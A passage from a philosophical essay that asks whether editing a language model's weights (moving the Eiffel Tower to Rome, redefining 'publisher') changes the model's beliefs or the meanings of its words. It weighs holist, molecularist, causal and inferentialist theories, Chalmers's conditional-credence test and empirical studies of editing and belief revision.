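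Block's remaining response is to accept that there is no real difference between changing a meaning and changing a belief. He associates this position with Quine, Donald Davidson and Putnam. Putnam and Stephen Stich argued that translators must judge how to weigh similarities in reference and in use, and that this judgement depends partly on our values. On this view, once we know everything the edited model would output, we have nothing further to find out about whether the edit changed a belief or a concept.

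This is easier to accept for borderline cases than for clear ones. Anna and Ben both started saying "Tom is a bachelor", Anna because she learned that Tom isn't married and Ben because he calls married men bachelors. We would expect them to go on to say very different things. If saying that Ben changed what he means by "bachelor" helps us predict what he will say, that is a reason to keep the distinction between changes of belief and changes of meaning, even if it has no sharp boundary.

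Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that holists don't need any of these responses, because a word's meaning could depend on all of a speaker's beliefs without changing every time one of them does. A final grade, for example, depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework, but one better quiz score may leave it the same. Every change of belief would change a meaning only if different sets of beliefs always produced different meanings, and holism itself doesn't require that.

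Jackman's own example of such a view starts from the principle of charity, on which a word refers to whatever makes the speaker's beliefs true as far as possible, with the most central beliefs given more weight. An edited model that says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may still say that the Tower is made of iron and was built for the 1889 World's Fair. The structure in Paris fits those claims better than anything in Rome does, so the name still refers to it and the model has a false belief about where it is. In the definition case, the result depends on the model's other answers. If the model still classifies Victoria University Press as a publisher and only recites the new definition, publishing companies fit its use of the word best. If it rejects both the old and the new instances, as LLaMA sometimes did after ROME edits, perhaps nothing fits its use well.

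This version of holism is the most useful one for edited models, because it allows a single false answer to be just that.

### Which links are part of the meaning?

Molecularists can also say that some edits change beliefs and others change meanings, depending on which inferences an edit breaks. Breaking the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried" would change the meaning of "bachelor", but breaking a link to "untidy" wouldn't.

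It is hard to find any inference that a speaker must draw from the name "Eiffel Tower". "In France" is a poor candidate, and even "is a tower" is doubtful, since someone told that the structure is really a giant sculpture could go on talking about it. So the Tower edit should count as a change of belief. The words "in" and "Rome" probably keep their meanings as well. Shi's repairs suggest that the links from a place to its capital or country still work once a model has the right internal state.

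The failures on reversed yes-or-no questions are harder for this view to explain, since being able to reverse a statement about a capital is plausibly part of understanding "capital of". However, molecularists usually require only a general disposition to draw the inference, and a model could have that disposition even if it fails to draw the inference for the edited capital.

Whether the definition edit changes a word's meaning depends on the inferences that the definition supports. A model that infers "is very tall" from "is a publisher", and no longer infers "brings out books", now uses the word with a different meaning. Fine-tuning a model to recite the definition doesn't change the word's meaning if the model still makes the same inferences as before.

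All of this assumes that we can tell which inferences are part of a word's meaning. *A Philosophy of Model Editing* makes a similar assumption when it recommends changing "epistemic content without harming ontology". But picking out those inferences seems to require a distinction between sentences that are true because of what their words mean and sentences whose truth also depends on the world. Quine argued that there is no such distinction. Philosophers have become more hopeful about defending one, and David Chalmers has proposed a test that uses conditional credences, but the distinction remains controversial.

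Some critics argue that without a principled line between inferences that count toward meaning and those that don't, all inferences must count, and molecularism collapses into holism. Block replies that this doesn't follow, just as the lack of a principled line between bald and not bald doesn't make everyone bald. Some inferences may clearly count and others clearly not, even if the boundary between them is blurred.

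Another problem is that there may be too few definitional truths to distinguish the meanings of different words. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, points out that "Cats are grown-up kittens" has an exact counterpart in "Dogs are grown-up puppies". If we ignore the words themselves and look only at the pattern of inferences, truths like these don't distinguish "cat" from "dog". To do that, we need inferences such as the one from "dog" to "barks", which doesn't hold by definition.

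This matters for edits that move things between categories. Suppose an edit swapped everything a model said about cats and dogs, and about kittens and puppies. The definitional inferences would keep the same pattern, so they couldn't show that the words had been swapped. We would notice only from what the model said about barking, climbing trees and so on. A molecularist who wants to detect the swap has to count some of these inferences about behavior as part of the meaning, and explain why others don't count.

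The philosopher David Lewis suggested a less rigid approach, in which a word has to satisfy only most of a list of inferences. For "publisher", the list might be that a publisher brings out books, can reject a manuscript and has authors, and any two of these would be enough. A tester could then count how many of the inferences a model still makes after an edit. This makes the result less sensitive to a single failure, but someone still has to choose the list, and Block warns that more than one meaning might satisfy it.

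In Akeel Bilgrami's view, the inferences relevant to meaning vary with the conversation. When someone offers sugar with coffee, it matters that sugar is sweet but not where it comes from. By this standard, the edited model and its user mean the same thing by "Eiffel Tower" when they discuss its height. But when the user asks how to get there, the location becomes relevant, and the two might no longer mean the same thing. That would be a problem, because in this conversation the user needs to be able to say that the model is wrong. Bilgrami avoids this by leaving whatever the speakers disagree about out of the shared meaning, which makes that meaning less useful for explaining what they say.

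### Reference without true beliefs

On causal theories, a name refers to a thing because a chain of uses leads back to it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a logic student called Luke. Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel. Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano.

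The edited model is in at least as good a position as Luke, because it has one false sentence about the Tower and usually many true ones. If its words refer at all, "Eiffel Tower" refers to the structure in Paris, and its answer "Rome" is false. What the name refers to doesn't depend on whether the model goes on to answer "Italy" or "France". Editing also preserves the chain, because the editor types "The Eiffel Tower" to change what the model says about the Tower, and this adds another use of the name to the same chain.

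A name's reference can still shift over time. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding. If people spent decades using "Eiffel Tower" for a building in Rome, the name might come to refer to that building, but a single edit to one model is far too small a change to do this.

All of this applies only if the model's words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community whose use of the word leads back to its referent. They think the way models talk counts in favour of this, but don't claim to have settled it. They compare Luke's message with a trail of ants that spells out the same sentence by chance. The trail refers to nothing because no history connects it with Peano, whereas a model learns from text that people wrote about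 him.

Critics have questioned whether this is enough. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Saul Kripke, one of the founders of this approach, held that a speaker borrows a name's reference only by intending to use the name as others do. A model without intentions couldn't do that. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that the history of a model's training text explains how its words connect with earlier human uses, but doesn't fully explain what reference is. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) discusses an argument that models can't understand language because they have no perceptual contact with the things speakers refer to. The standard causal view can answer this last argument, because it allows people today to refer to Shakespeare without having met him.

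If the critics are right, "Eiffel Tower" had no reference for the model before the edit, so the edit can't have changed its reference. Users would still read the output as a false sentence about the Tower, because the words have their usual reference for them.

For the definition edit, a causal theorist can appeal to deference. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the sentence is false, because they use "beech" for whatever experts call beeches. Likewise, if a model calls the Empire State Building a publisher, its output would be a false statement about publishers. An explicit stipulation can override the usual reference, as when a contract defines "Trademarks" for its own purposes. But both parties can read the contract, whereas users of an edited model usually can't know that someone has changed a definition in its weights.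 That is a reason to keep reading "publisher" in the ordinary way, whatever the editor intended.

Mandelkern and Linzen allow, however, that a speaker might have to draw *some* appropriate inferences from a word to refer with it. A model that no longer connected "publisher" with anything in particular might not meet that requirement.

In other causal theories, a word's meaning depends on what causes a speaker to apply it, rather than on where the word came from. Classification tests therefore matter more, but mistakes are hard to explain. After a TAXI edit, a model applies "dog" to Siamese cats. Either it is wrong about Siamese cats, or "dog" now means "dog or Siamese cat". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no theory of this kind has solved it convincingly.

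### What speakers ought to infer

In Robert Brandom's version of inferentialism, words get their meanings from the inferences a community endorses, or those that speakers *should* draw, rather than those a particular speaker does draw. I may be wrong about the atomic number of gold, but changing my mind doesn't change which inference from "This is gold" is correct.

An edit changes what a model infers from "Eiffel Tower" or "publisher", but not what anyone should infer from them. So on this view both terms keep their meanings, and the edited model uses them incorrectly. The theory needs some refinement, though. If the correct inferences include every inference that happens to be reliable, then "gold" changes its meaning when gold becomes more expensive than platinum, and moving the real Tower to Rome would change the meaning of its name. The communal version has a related problem, because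 experts often change their minds.

It's less clear that these norms apply to a model. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, describes how a child learning to speak at first follows the rules of the language without grasping them. The parents grasp these rules about how the child's speech ought to be, and conclude that they ought to correct the child when it breaks them. Only later can the child criticise its own speech. On this account, what a learner says can be correct or incorrect before the learner understands any rule, so a model's failure to understand the rules wouldn't by itself exempt it from them.

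Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, suggest that training on human feedback gives models a connection to norms. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted scores. They also think Brandom's approach suits language models because it begins with public norms, so it doesn't require deciding first whether models have intentions. They acknowledge that the approach is in tension with how models compute.

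If norms come from human feedback, they apply to only some edited models. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was trained with such feedback, but GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which much of the early editing research used, were not. People may also prefer an answer because it is polite or clear, so their rankings only partly reflect which inferences are correct.

An edit also introduces a conflict between norms. The public's standard for the Tower requires "Paris" and "France", while the editor, who is now one of the model's trainers, wants "Rome" and presumably "Italy". When the model answers "Rome" and "France", its mistake is "Rome" by the public's standard and "France" by the editor's. In the Tower case, the choice of standard affects only which answer is wrong, but in the definition edit it affects what the word means. By the editor's standard, "publisher" in the model's output means a very tall building, even if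 the model never uses it that way. That is hard to believe, which suggests that an editor's wishes can't fix the meaning of a model's words unless the model's use of them fits those wishes at least to some extent.

### Newton's length and Einstein's

Philosophers of science ask a similar question about whether physicists changed their beliefs about length or replaced the concept of length when they moved from Newton's theory to Einstein's. Sellars (1973) observes in *Conceptual Change* that people on the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about which categories best show how those facts connect with others.

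Sellars thinks that to say what a word means is to say what job it does. The German "und" means "and" because it does the job in German that "and" does in English. Two jobs can be similar without being identical, like a bowler's in cricket and a pitcher's in baseball, so words can be more or less alike in meaning. How similar their jobs must be for us to count them as having the same meaning depends on our purpose.

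In a 1969 lecture published in *Notre Dame Lectures 1969-1986*, Sellars applies this to a physicist called Jones, who first believes that length doesn't depend on velocity and later that it does. Sellars argues that Jones has moved from one concept of length to another, although he seems to have changed his belief about a single thing. The two count as concepts of *length* because they do similar jobs, and in particular because both connect with the same ways of measuring things. Jones has also changed a belief, but it is about which concept of length belongs in the best available theory.

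The Tower edit is different because the Tower's location is not one of the principles that determine the role of its name, and the name can still refer to the same structure. The false inverse-cube law of gravity that Slocum and colleagues taught their model is a closer parallel, since the law of gravity helps determine the role of the word "gravity" in physics. If a model had used the inverse-cube law consistently, Sellars could have said that it had acquired a different concept of gravity. But their model treated the law as a mistake when it had to criticise a text, so it hadn't made the change consistently.

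Definition edits differ in how much they change a concept. The role of the word "publisher" has very little in common with that of "very tall building", so a model that fully adopted the second as the definition of the first would have a different concept, not a new variety of the old one. Giving "military person" the definition of a jockey changes less, because both terms describe people by occupation. Sellars admits that his approach leaves open how similar the roles must be for the concept to count as the same. But for an author looking for someone to print a novel, the meaning of "publisher" would have changed completely, even if a theorist saw some continuity in its grammar.

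Jones also differs from any edited model because he can compare the two concepts and say why he now prefers Einstein's. An editor who rewrites a definition gives the model the new words without a reason to prefer them, so even if the model's use of the term changed completely, it would not have undergone the change of belief that Jones did.

The table applies the theories to the two edits, on the assumption that the model's words have meanings at all.

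| Theory | Tower moved to Rome | "Publisher" redefined | Could experiments decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict holism | New meaning | New meaning | No, since any new answer is enough |
| Jackman's moderate holism | False belief | Depends on what best fits the model's overall use | Yes |
| Two-factor theory | Same reference, new internal role | Same reference, with a new role if the model uses the definition | Only how far the role has changed |
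| Molecularism | False belief | New meaning if the central inferences change | Yes, once someone has chosen those inferences |
| Causal theory based on a word's history | False belief | False beliefs about publishers | No, unless the model can no longer draw even basic inferences |
| Normative inferentialism | Mistake with an unchanged word | Mistake with an unchanged word, by the public's standard | No, since it depends on whose norms apply |
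| Sellars's comparison of jobs | Same job for most purposes | New job if the model uses the definition | Yes, once someone has chosen a purpose |

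## Can conditional credences separate a changed belief from a changed concept?

Quine claimed in 1951 that people can keep accepting any sentence, whatever happens, if they change enough of the other sentences they accept, and that no sentence is immune to revision. His doubts about meaning rest partly on these two claims. Knowledge editing seems to confirm the second, since an editor can make a model reject almost any sentence.

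Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, accept that people might give up any sentence, but they distinguish two ways of doing so. People can admit that what they said was false, or change or drop one of the concepts they used to say it. Suppose a neighbour says that her three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We don't believe her, but the child could convince us by explaining the theory and answering questions about it. If she says instead that her three-year-old is an adult, and insists that she means it literally, we end up not understanding her. No child she could show us would prove her right, and at most we would find out what she had meant.

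"The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" resembles the claim about Russell's theory, since we know what it would be like for it to be true. If a model calls Paris the capital of England but denies that England's capital is Paris, its answers are closer to the claim that a toddler is an adult.

Grice and Strawson allow that in some cases, perhaps in science, it would be pointless to ask which kind of change has happened, and they don't offer a test for telling the two apart. Later philosophers have looked for such a test in people's degrees of belief.

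### Degrees of belief and what a sentence means

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A conditional credence, written cr(S|E), is someone's degree of belief in S, supposing that E is true. The philosopher Hartry Field used conditional credences to define conceptual role in 1977. On his account, two sentences have the same role for a person if the person has the same credence in both on every supposition. "Tom is a bachelor" and "Tom is an unmarried man" have the same role for Anna if no supposition would make her more confident of one than of the other. The definition covers merely probable inferences as well as strict ones.

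Field's definition compares sentences for one person at one time. If we used it to compare a person at different times, ordinary learning would count as a change of role. While Anna doesn't know whether Tom is married, supposing that he wears a ring makes her doubt that he is a bachelor. After she learns that he is single, supposing this makes little difference. Her conditional credence has changed, but she still means the same thing by "bachelor".

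Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, avoids this problem by comparing someone's credence after learning something with the conditional credence they had beforehand. His principle is

cr₂(S) = cr₁(S|E),

where cr₁ is the person's credence at the earlier time, cr₂ is their credence at the later time, and E describes everything relevant they have learned in between. The equation holds if the person is fully rational and the content of S hasn't changed. So if it fails, the person has been less than fully rational or S has changed its content. (Words like "now" can also change what a sentence expresses, but they don't matter for these examples.)

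In Chalmers's example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. He then meets a tidy, unmarried man of 25, and defends his claim by saying that bachelors have to be over 30. How we should interpret this depends on what Fred would have said earlier if asked to suppose that such a man existed. If he would have denied that the man was a bachelor, he has always used the word in an unusual way. But if he would have admitted that his claim was false in that case, his later answer violates the principle, so as long as he is fully rational, he must have changed what he means by "bachelor".

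*Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, a handout in which Chalmers sets out the argument, applies this test to a case from Hilary Putnam. If we discovered that the creatures we call cats were robots controlled from Mars, we would probably give up the sentence "All cats are animals". If we already agree that the sentence would be false on that supposition, then giving it up would reflect a discovery about cats, and "cat" would keep its meaning. So a model that stops accepting such a central sentence hasn't necessarily changed a concept.

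### Three edited models

Let E be "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and S be "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy". The numbers here are invented. Before the edit, the model's credence in S given E is 0.9, which leaves room for other towns called Rome, such as Rome in the US state of Georgia. After the edit, its credence in E is 0.95.

Since the edited model isn't certain of E, the principle needs a small adjustment. The usual one comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and Chalmers notes that his argument also works with it:

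cr₂(S) = cr₂(E) × cr₁(S|E) + cr₂(not E) × cr₁(S|not E).

The first product is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The second is at most 0.05, so the model's new credence that the Tower is in Italy should be between 0.855 and 0.905. The table gives three ways the edit might turn out.

| Case | Credence in Italy, supposing Rome | Credence in Italy | Range that coherence allows | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
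| A | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.855 to 0.905 | Revised belief |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19 to 0.24 | Coherent, but with a changed link |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.855 to 0.905 | Incoherent |

In case A, the model still links Rome to Italy, and its credence about the country has changed along with its credence about the city. (If the model would otherwise put the Tower in Paris, its credence that the Tower is in Italy should be close to 0.855, so 0.88 is slightly too high, but not by enough to matter.) In case B, the model's credences are consistent with each other, but supposing that the Tower is in Rome no longer makes it confident that the Tower is in Italy.

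The model's credences in case C are incoherent. Its credence in S and E together should be 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, but its credence in S alone is only 0.2, and nobody can coherently be more confident of S and E together than of S. The 0.9 must come from a separate question that asks the model to suppose E. If the tester calculated it by dividing the credence in S and E together by the credence in E, it could be at most 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21.

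Chalmers's principle doesn't distinguish case B from case C, because in both the conditional credence is 0.9 before the edit and the credence is 0.2 afterwards. To tell them apart, the tester has to ask for the conditional credence again after the edit.

Case B doesn't by itself show a changed concept. The model might now believe that Rome is in France, which a tester can check by asking about Rome. It might also have lost the link through damage to its weights. Better evidence of a new meaning would be that the edited sentence now behaves as some other sentence did before the edit. If "is in Rome" has come to mean "has a close tie to Rome", then on every supposition, the edited model's credence in "The Tower is in Rome" should be about the same as the unedited model's credence in "The Tower has a close tie to Rome". This test applies Field's definition across an edit and is much more demanding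 than finding one broken link.

Case A doesn't prove that the meaning has stayed the same, either. In *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms*, Topey imagines someone who starts using "equilateral" to mean "equiangular". Their credence in "All equilateral triangles are equiangular" is 1 both before and after the change, so testing that sentence doesn't reveal it. A tester therefore needs to try many sentences.

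### Describing the case in other words

Chalmers built his argument on an older test from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. To find out what someone means by "Pferd", the German word for horse, Carnap proposed describing possible animals and asking which ones the word applies to. If the person gives different answers about the same fully described animal at two different times, and reasons well both times, the word's meaning has changed for them. New information about the animal can't explain the change, because the description already covers everything relevant.

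This would improve the tests of edited definitions. ConceptEdit's questions are about named things, such as whether Victoria University Press is a publisher. A model that answers "no" after an edit might have changed its beliefs about that company. The tester could instead describe a company in a two-storey building that signs contracts with authors, prints their books and sells them to shops, and then ask whether it is a publisher. If the model said "yes" before the edit and "no" after it, a false belief about the company couldn't be the reason.

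A tester could ask a similar question of the model that places the Tower in Rome. The model would be asked to suppose that the iron tower built for the 1889 World's Fair stands beside the Seine, a short walk from the Louvre, and has never been moved. If only the model's belief has changed, it should answer that in this case the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because someone who is wrong about where a thing is can usually still say what would make them wrong. If the model understands the description and still answers that "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would be true, the meaning of the sentence may have changed.

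That second answer would be weaker evidence after a weight edit than from a person. ROME makes the name "Eiffel Tower" bring up "Rome" in almost any context, and models edited on DiCaprio's citizenship completed even the negated statement about it with "Syria". A tester should also ask whether "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" would be true. If the model accepts both sentences, it is probably repeating the edited answer.

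Chalmers admits a more basic limitation, that the words in the description must keep their meanings. An edit to "publisher" could also affect "prints" or "authors". The tester can check those words the same way, but only by using still other words.

### An edit compared with an ideal reasoner

In their 2024 critique, Hase and colleagues ran a quantitative experiment fairly similar to the Rome example. They built an artificial world from Wikidata in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where people studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. They wrote 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world, covering 100,000 true facts, and used them to train a small language model with 83 million weights from scratch.

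They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. This statistical model follows the rules of probability exactly, so they could use it to calculate how confident a rational reader should be of each claim. For each person and relation, it counts how often the text gives each answer, adds one to every count, and divides by the total.

An invented example shows how an edit about a person's school can change the probability of his occupation. There are only two schools, and the text states eight times that Arthur Green went to the architecture school and never that he went to the law school. The probability that he went to the architecture school is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9. If 70% of people from that school and 5% of people from the law school become architects, the probability that Green is an architect is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635. An edit can count as 1,000 new statements that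 he went to the law school. The probability that he went there then rises to 1,001 / 1,010, or about 0.99, and the probability that he is an architect falls to about 0.06. The probability of becoming an architect given each school hasn't changed, as in case A.

Hase and colleagues tested 5,000 edits of this kind. In some, they gave the new statement a weight of 1,000, and in others only enough weight to reach a probability of 0.95. They made the edits with a restricted form of fine-tuning that changes the same type of matrix as ROME and that other researchers had found to work about as well. The table shows average errors, where zero is perfect, for the edits that should also have changed the answer to a second, "downstream" question about the same person.

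| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on the downstream fact | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Error in the probability of the edited fact | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Error in the probability of the downstream fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Error in combining a sentence with "is true" or "is false" | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Error with "not" | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Error with "and" | 0.34 | 0.34 |
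| Error with "or" | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The fall from 0.97 to 0.01 could happen without the model forgetting anything, because the edit changed the correct answer and a model that kept its old answers would show the same fall. In one case, the edit gave Grace Stone Coates a different university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but didn't change her occupation.

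In the Tower example, the first number was the model's own conditional credence before the edit. Hase and colleagues instead used the Bayesian model's conditional credences, which their small model may never have shared. It could have scored 0.97 before the edit by memorising each person's occupation separately, without learning that occupation was related to education. In that case, the model would have fallen short of an ideal reader without violating Chalmers's principle, which compares a speaker only with their earlier self. Chalmers lists the objection that people don't always have the conditional credences he needs, and this model may be an example.

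Hase and colleagues point out that two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started with different beliefs, which is another reason to compare a model with itself. They mention an experiment by Betz and Richardson (2023) that compared a model's later probabilities with its earlier ones, though in a much simpler world, whose inhabitants were related only by their order.

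Credences can also help test whether an edit changed the model's concepts of "not", "and" and "or". A rational reader's credence in "not A" is 1 minus their credence in A, and they are never more confident of "A and B" than of A. The small model broke such rules before the edit, and its errors with these words hardly changed afterwards. It could reproduce the sentences containing them but apparently hadn't learned what they mean. The edit can't have changed the model's concept of negation if it never had one. However, the gap between asserting a sentence and calling it true widened after the edit. The model gave Coates's new university a high probability but didn't treat the resulting sentence as true.

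Hase and colleagues expect that a larger model might do better on all of these tests, since theirs lacked some basic logical abilities. The experiment shows how to measure a failed consequence precisely, but we can't infer much from its results about how today's models would score.

### How models revise beliefs without an edit

A violation of Chalmers's principle can reveal a changed concept only if the speaker is otherwise rational. So before attributing a violation to an edit, we need to know how well unedited models revise their views when a prompt gives them new information.

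One standard comes from the classical theory of belief revision, which deals with full belief and requires an agent to give up as little as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the theory's core is still the AGM model, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models against the AGM rules in 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves, but they systematically changed more than they needed to, giving up beliefs unrelated to the new claim. Over several revisions in a row, they held on to information that had been withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better at single revisions but got worse faster over repeated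 ones. An earlier test of about 30 models, *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024), found that those that were good at changing their conclusions often did so when they shouldn't have.

Weight edits have much the same two faults as updating a model through new information in its prompt. Old answers persist, and answers about unrelated facts change. Neither fault alone shows that an edit produced something other than a belief, unless models also revise no beliefs when they read new information in a prompt.

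Studies of degrees of belief give more favourable results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures how closely changes in models' credences correlate with those that probability theory requires. The correlation was higher for larger and more capable models across five model families. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models generally obey the basic rules of probability when they give all their probabilities in one conversation. But after only a few pieces of evidence, their credences were far from those of an ideal Bayesian with the same evidence. Longer reasoning narrowed the gap, and Gemma-4-31B-it then did as well as the ideal Bayesian on the task that used these credences.

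So a model can satisfy the rules that apply at one time and still update badly. We might expect a capable model to avoid the incoherence of case C when a tester asks all the questions together, but not necessarily to end up in case A. And if a model violates Chalmers's principle, an obvious explanation besides a new meaning is that the model isn't very good at updating.

### An edit is not evidence

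The principle describes what someone should believe after learning something, and an edited model probably hasn't learned anything. Suppose a pill makes someone certain that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, though they haven't seen it there or heard that it is. The principle doesn't specify what else they should believe, because they have no new evidence.

Most edits are more like the pill than a news report. They come without a source, so the model has no basis for deciding how far to trust them, and a rational agent would probably reject a bare claim that the Tower is in Rome. In conversation, models do reject some false claims, and Hase and colleagues suggest that this may depend on how authoritative the user seems. But an editor wants the model to accept the claim regardless. AGM theory likewise assumes that new information is always accepted, and *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the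 field, lists this assumption among the standard criticisms of the theory.

Hase and colleagues doubt that an edit would trigger any learned process of belief revision, because of how models are trained. Training rewards a model for predicting a fixed body of text, and human feedback also comes from a fixed set of judgements. Neither requires the model to take in new information about the world over time. But Hase and colleagues also cite Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), who found that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have been more informative. Training may therefore already give models some ability to weigh what they are trained on.

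If an edit isn't evidence, calling the result irrational is also misleading. Fred is irrational if he responds badly to what he sees, but an edited model hasn't responded to anything. A violation after an edit could mean that the words have changed meaning, that the model reasons poorly, or that the editor has damaged something.

The lack of evidence causes another problem, because Chalmers's principle also requires the evidence sentence E to keep its meaning. Chalmers responds to this problem by saying that learning something doesn't usually involve the sentence E at all. Fred sees a tidy young man, for example, and we can say what he saw without relying on Fred's words. An edited model has no comparable observation, only the sentence that the editor installed. If the edit changed what "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" means, the model never came to believe what the tester means by E, and its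 low credence in "Italy" needn't be a mistake.

Topey has a different objection, which applies even to people who do have evidence. If thousands of English speakers told you that not all vixens are foxes, you would have good reason to think that you were using "vixen" differently from everyone else, and you should probably change your use. But you can work this out now, so your credence in "All vixens are foxes", conditional on their telling you this, should already be low. The principle would then hold even though the meaning changed. If Topey is right, fully rational speakers never violate the principle, so violations can't be used to detect when they change a meaning.

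This is a serious objection to using the principle against Quine, as Chalmers intended, but it matters less for weight edits. Topey's speakers change what their words mean for reasons they could have foreseen, whereas no supposition about publishers would lead a model to predict that an editor would redefine "publisher". A change of meaning imposed from outside can still show up as a violation of the principle, although damage to the model can produce the same violation.

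The lower limit of 0.855 in case C follows only from the credences the model has at one time, however it came to have them. The person who took the pill would also be incoherent if they were nearly sure that the Tower was in Rome, nearly sure that this would put it in Italy, and nearly sure that it wasn't in Italy. The test for incoherence is therefore better justified than the test for a changed concept.

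### Measuring a model's credences

All three cases assume that a tester can measure a model's confidence in S on the supposition that E. The easiest way is to put E in the prompt and ask about S, which is also what an in-context edit does. But a model may treat the supposition as fiction. The "Imagine that" prompts given to LLaMA could have had this effect.

The wording also matters because of a distinction in Chalmers's account of meaning. If the Eiffel Tower really *is* in Rome, many photographs of Paris are fakes, but if it *had been* built in Rome, those photographs would just show something else. Conditional credence concerns the first supposition, while "Imagine that" suggests the second. Both put the Tower in Italy, so the difference wouldn't affect the country question, but it would affect many other consequences a tester might try.

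A tester could avoid suppositions by dividing the model's credence in "The Tower is in Rome and in Italy" by its credence in "The Tower is in Rome". Before the edit, both credences are tiny, so small errors can change the ratio a lot. If the correct values are 0.0009 and 0.001, the ratio is 0.9, but an estimate of the first that is 0.0005 too low reduces the ratio to 0.4. After the edit, both credences are large and the ratio is much more reliable, but there is no reliable ratio from before the edit to compare it with.

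Perhaps nobody has a fixed conditional credence for every supposition, either. Rupert (2016), in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*, argues against the assumption that having a concept lets a person know in advance what would count for or against applying it. On this view, we gain some of our knowledge of how to respond to evidence only when we have the experience itself. This is hardly a worry for questions as simple as which country Rome is in, but it is more serious for claims with large and unfamiliar consequences, such as a new law of gravity.

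A further difficulty is that a language model can express confidence through its output probabilities or in words. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with Beyoncé's latest album. A model could express 80% confidence by giving the title *Cowboy Carter* a probability of 0.8. It could also give a probability of 1 to the answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it", in which case the title also has a probability of 1. Raising the title's probability wouldn't necessarily change the confidence stated in the answer. Training on human feedback encourages models to express uncertainty in words or not at all, and it can make output probabilities a less accurate guide to confidence. Hase and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether an editor should change the probabilities or the stated confidence.

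Mixing two ways of measuring credence could produce case C by accident. ROME works directly on next-word probabilities, so an edited model may give "Rome" a probability of 0.95 but report only 20% confidence when asked about Italy. If the tester takes the first number from the next-word probabilities and the second from the model's stated confidence, the model will look incoherent because of the mismatched measurements. Using one method for every number, then repeating the test with the other, would reduce this risk.

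*BASIL* (2025) uses "belief" for the probabilities a model gives when asked, without assuming that they match anything inside it. These probabilities are enough to show whether a model's answers are coherent. But to say that a model has revised a belief, we need some reason to think that the probabilities would also predict its other behaviour. Smolin and Wilder found that they do for the most capable unedited models. Running their experiment on an edited model, with questions about the Tower, would show whether that model has a stable credence to measure.

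### When learning changes the link

A rational person's conditional credence can change even when the measurements are perfect and the evidence is real. Jeffrey argued in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that updating by the standard rule is right only if the person fully believes the evidence and its relevance to every other claim stays the same. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that this relevance often changes, because people tend to learn something about *how* a claim is true when they learn that it is true.

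Yablo's main example uses coins. Al and Betty each toss one, and E is the claim that at least one coin landed heads. Two heads, heads for Al alone, heads for Betty alone, and two tails are equally likely, so the probability of two heads given E is 1/3. It stays 1/3 if we learn E from a sign that says only that the coins weren't both tails. But suppose we see the coin on the left land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is hidden. The hidden coin has an even chance of being heads, so the probability of two heads is now 1/2. We are certain of E in both cases, but in the second, the probability of two heads given E has changed from 1/3 to 1/2.

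The standard reply is that someone who sees the left coin has learned more than E. If the evidence includes everything they saw, the old conditional credences give the right answer. Yablo accepts that this can work but doubts that people could state everything relevant about an observation, or know in advance what they would conclude from it.

The same thing can happen with the Eiffel Tower. Suppose a model reads thousands of documents about engineers who took the Tower apart and shipped it across the Atlantic to Rome, Georgia. It should become confident that the Tower is in Rome, and its credence that the Tower is in Italy, given that it is in Rome, should fall well below 0.9. These credences could look exactly like case B, even though the model has learned something and "Rome", "Italy" and "in" all mean what they did before.

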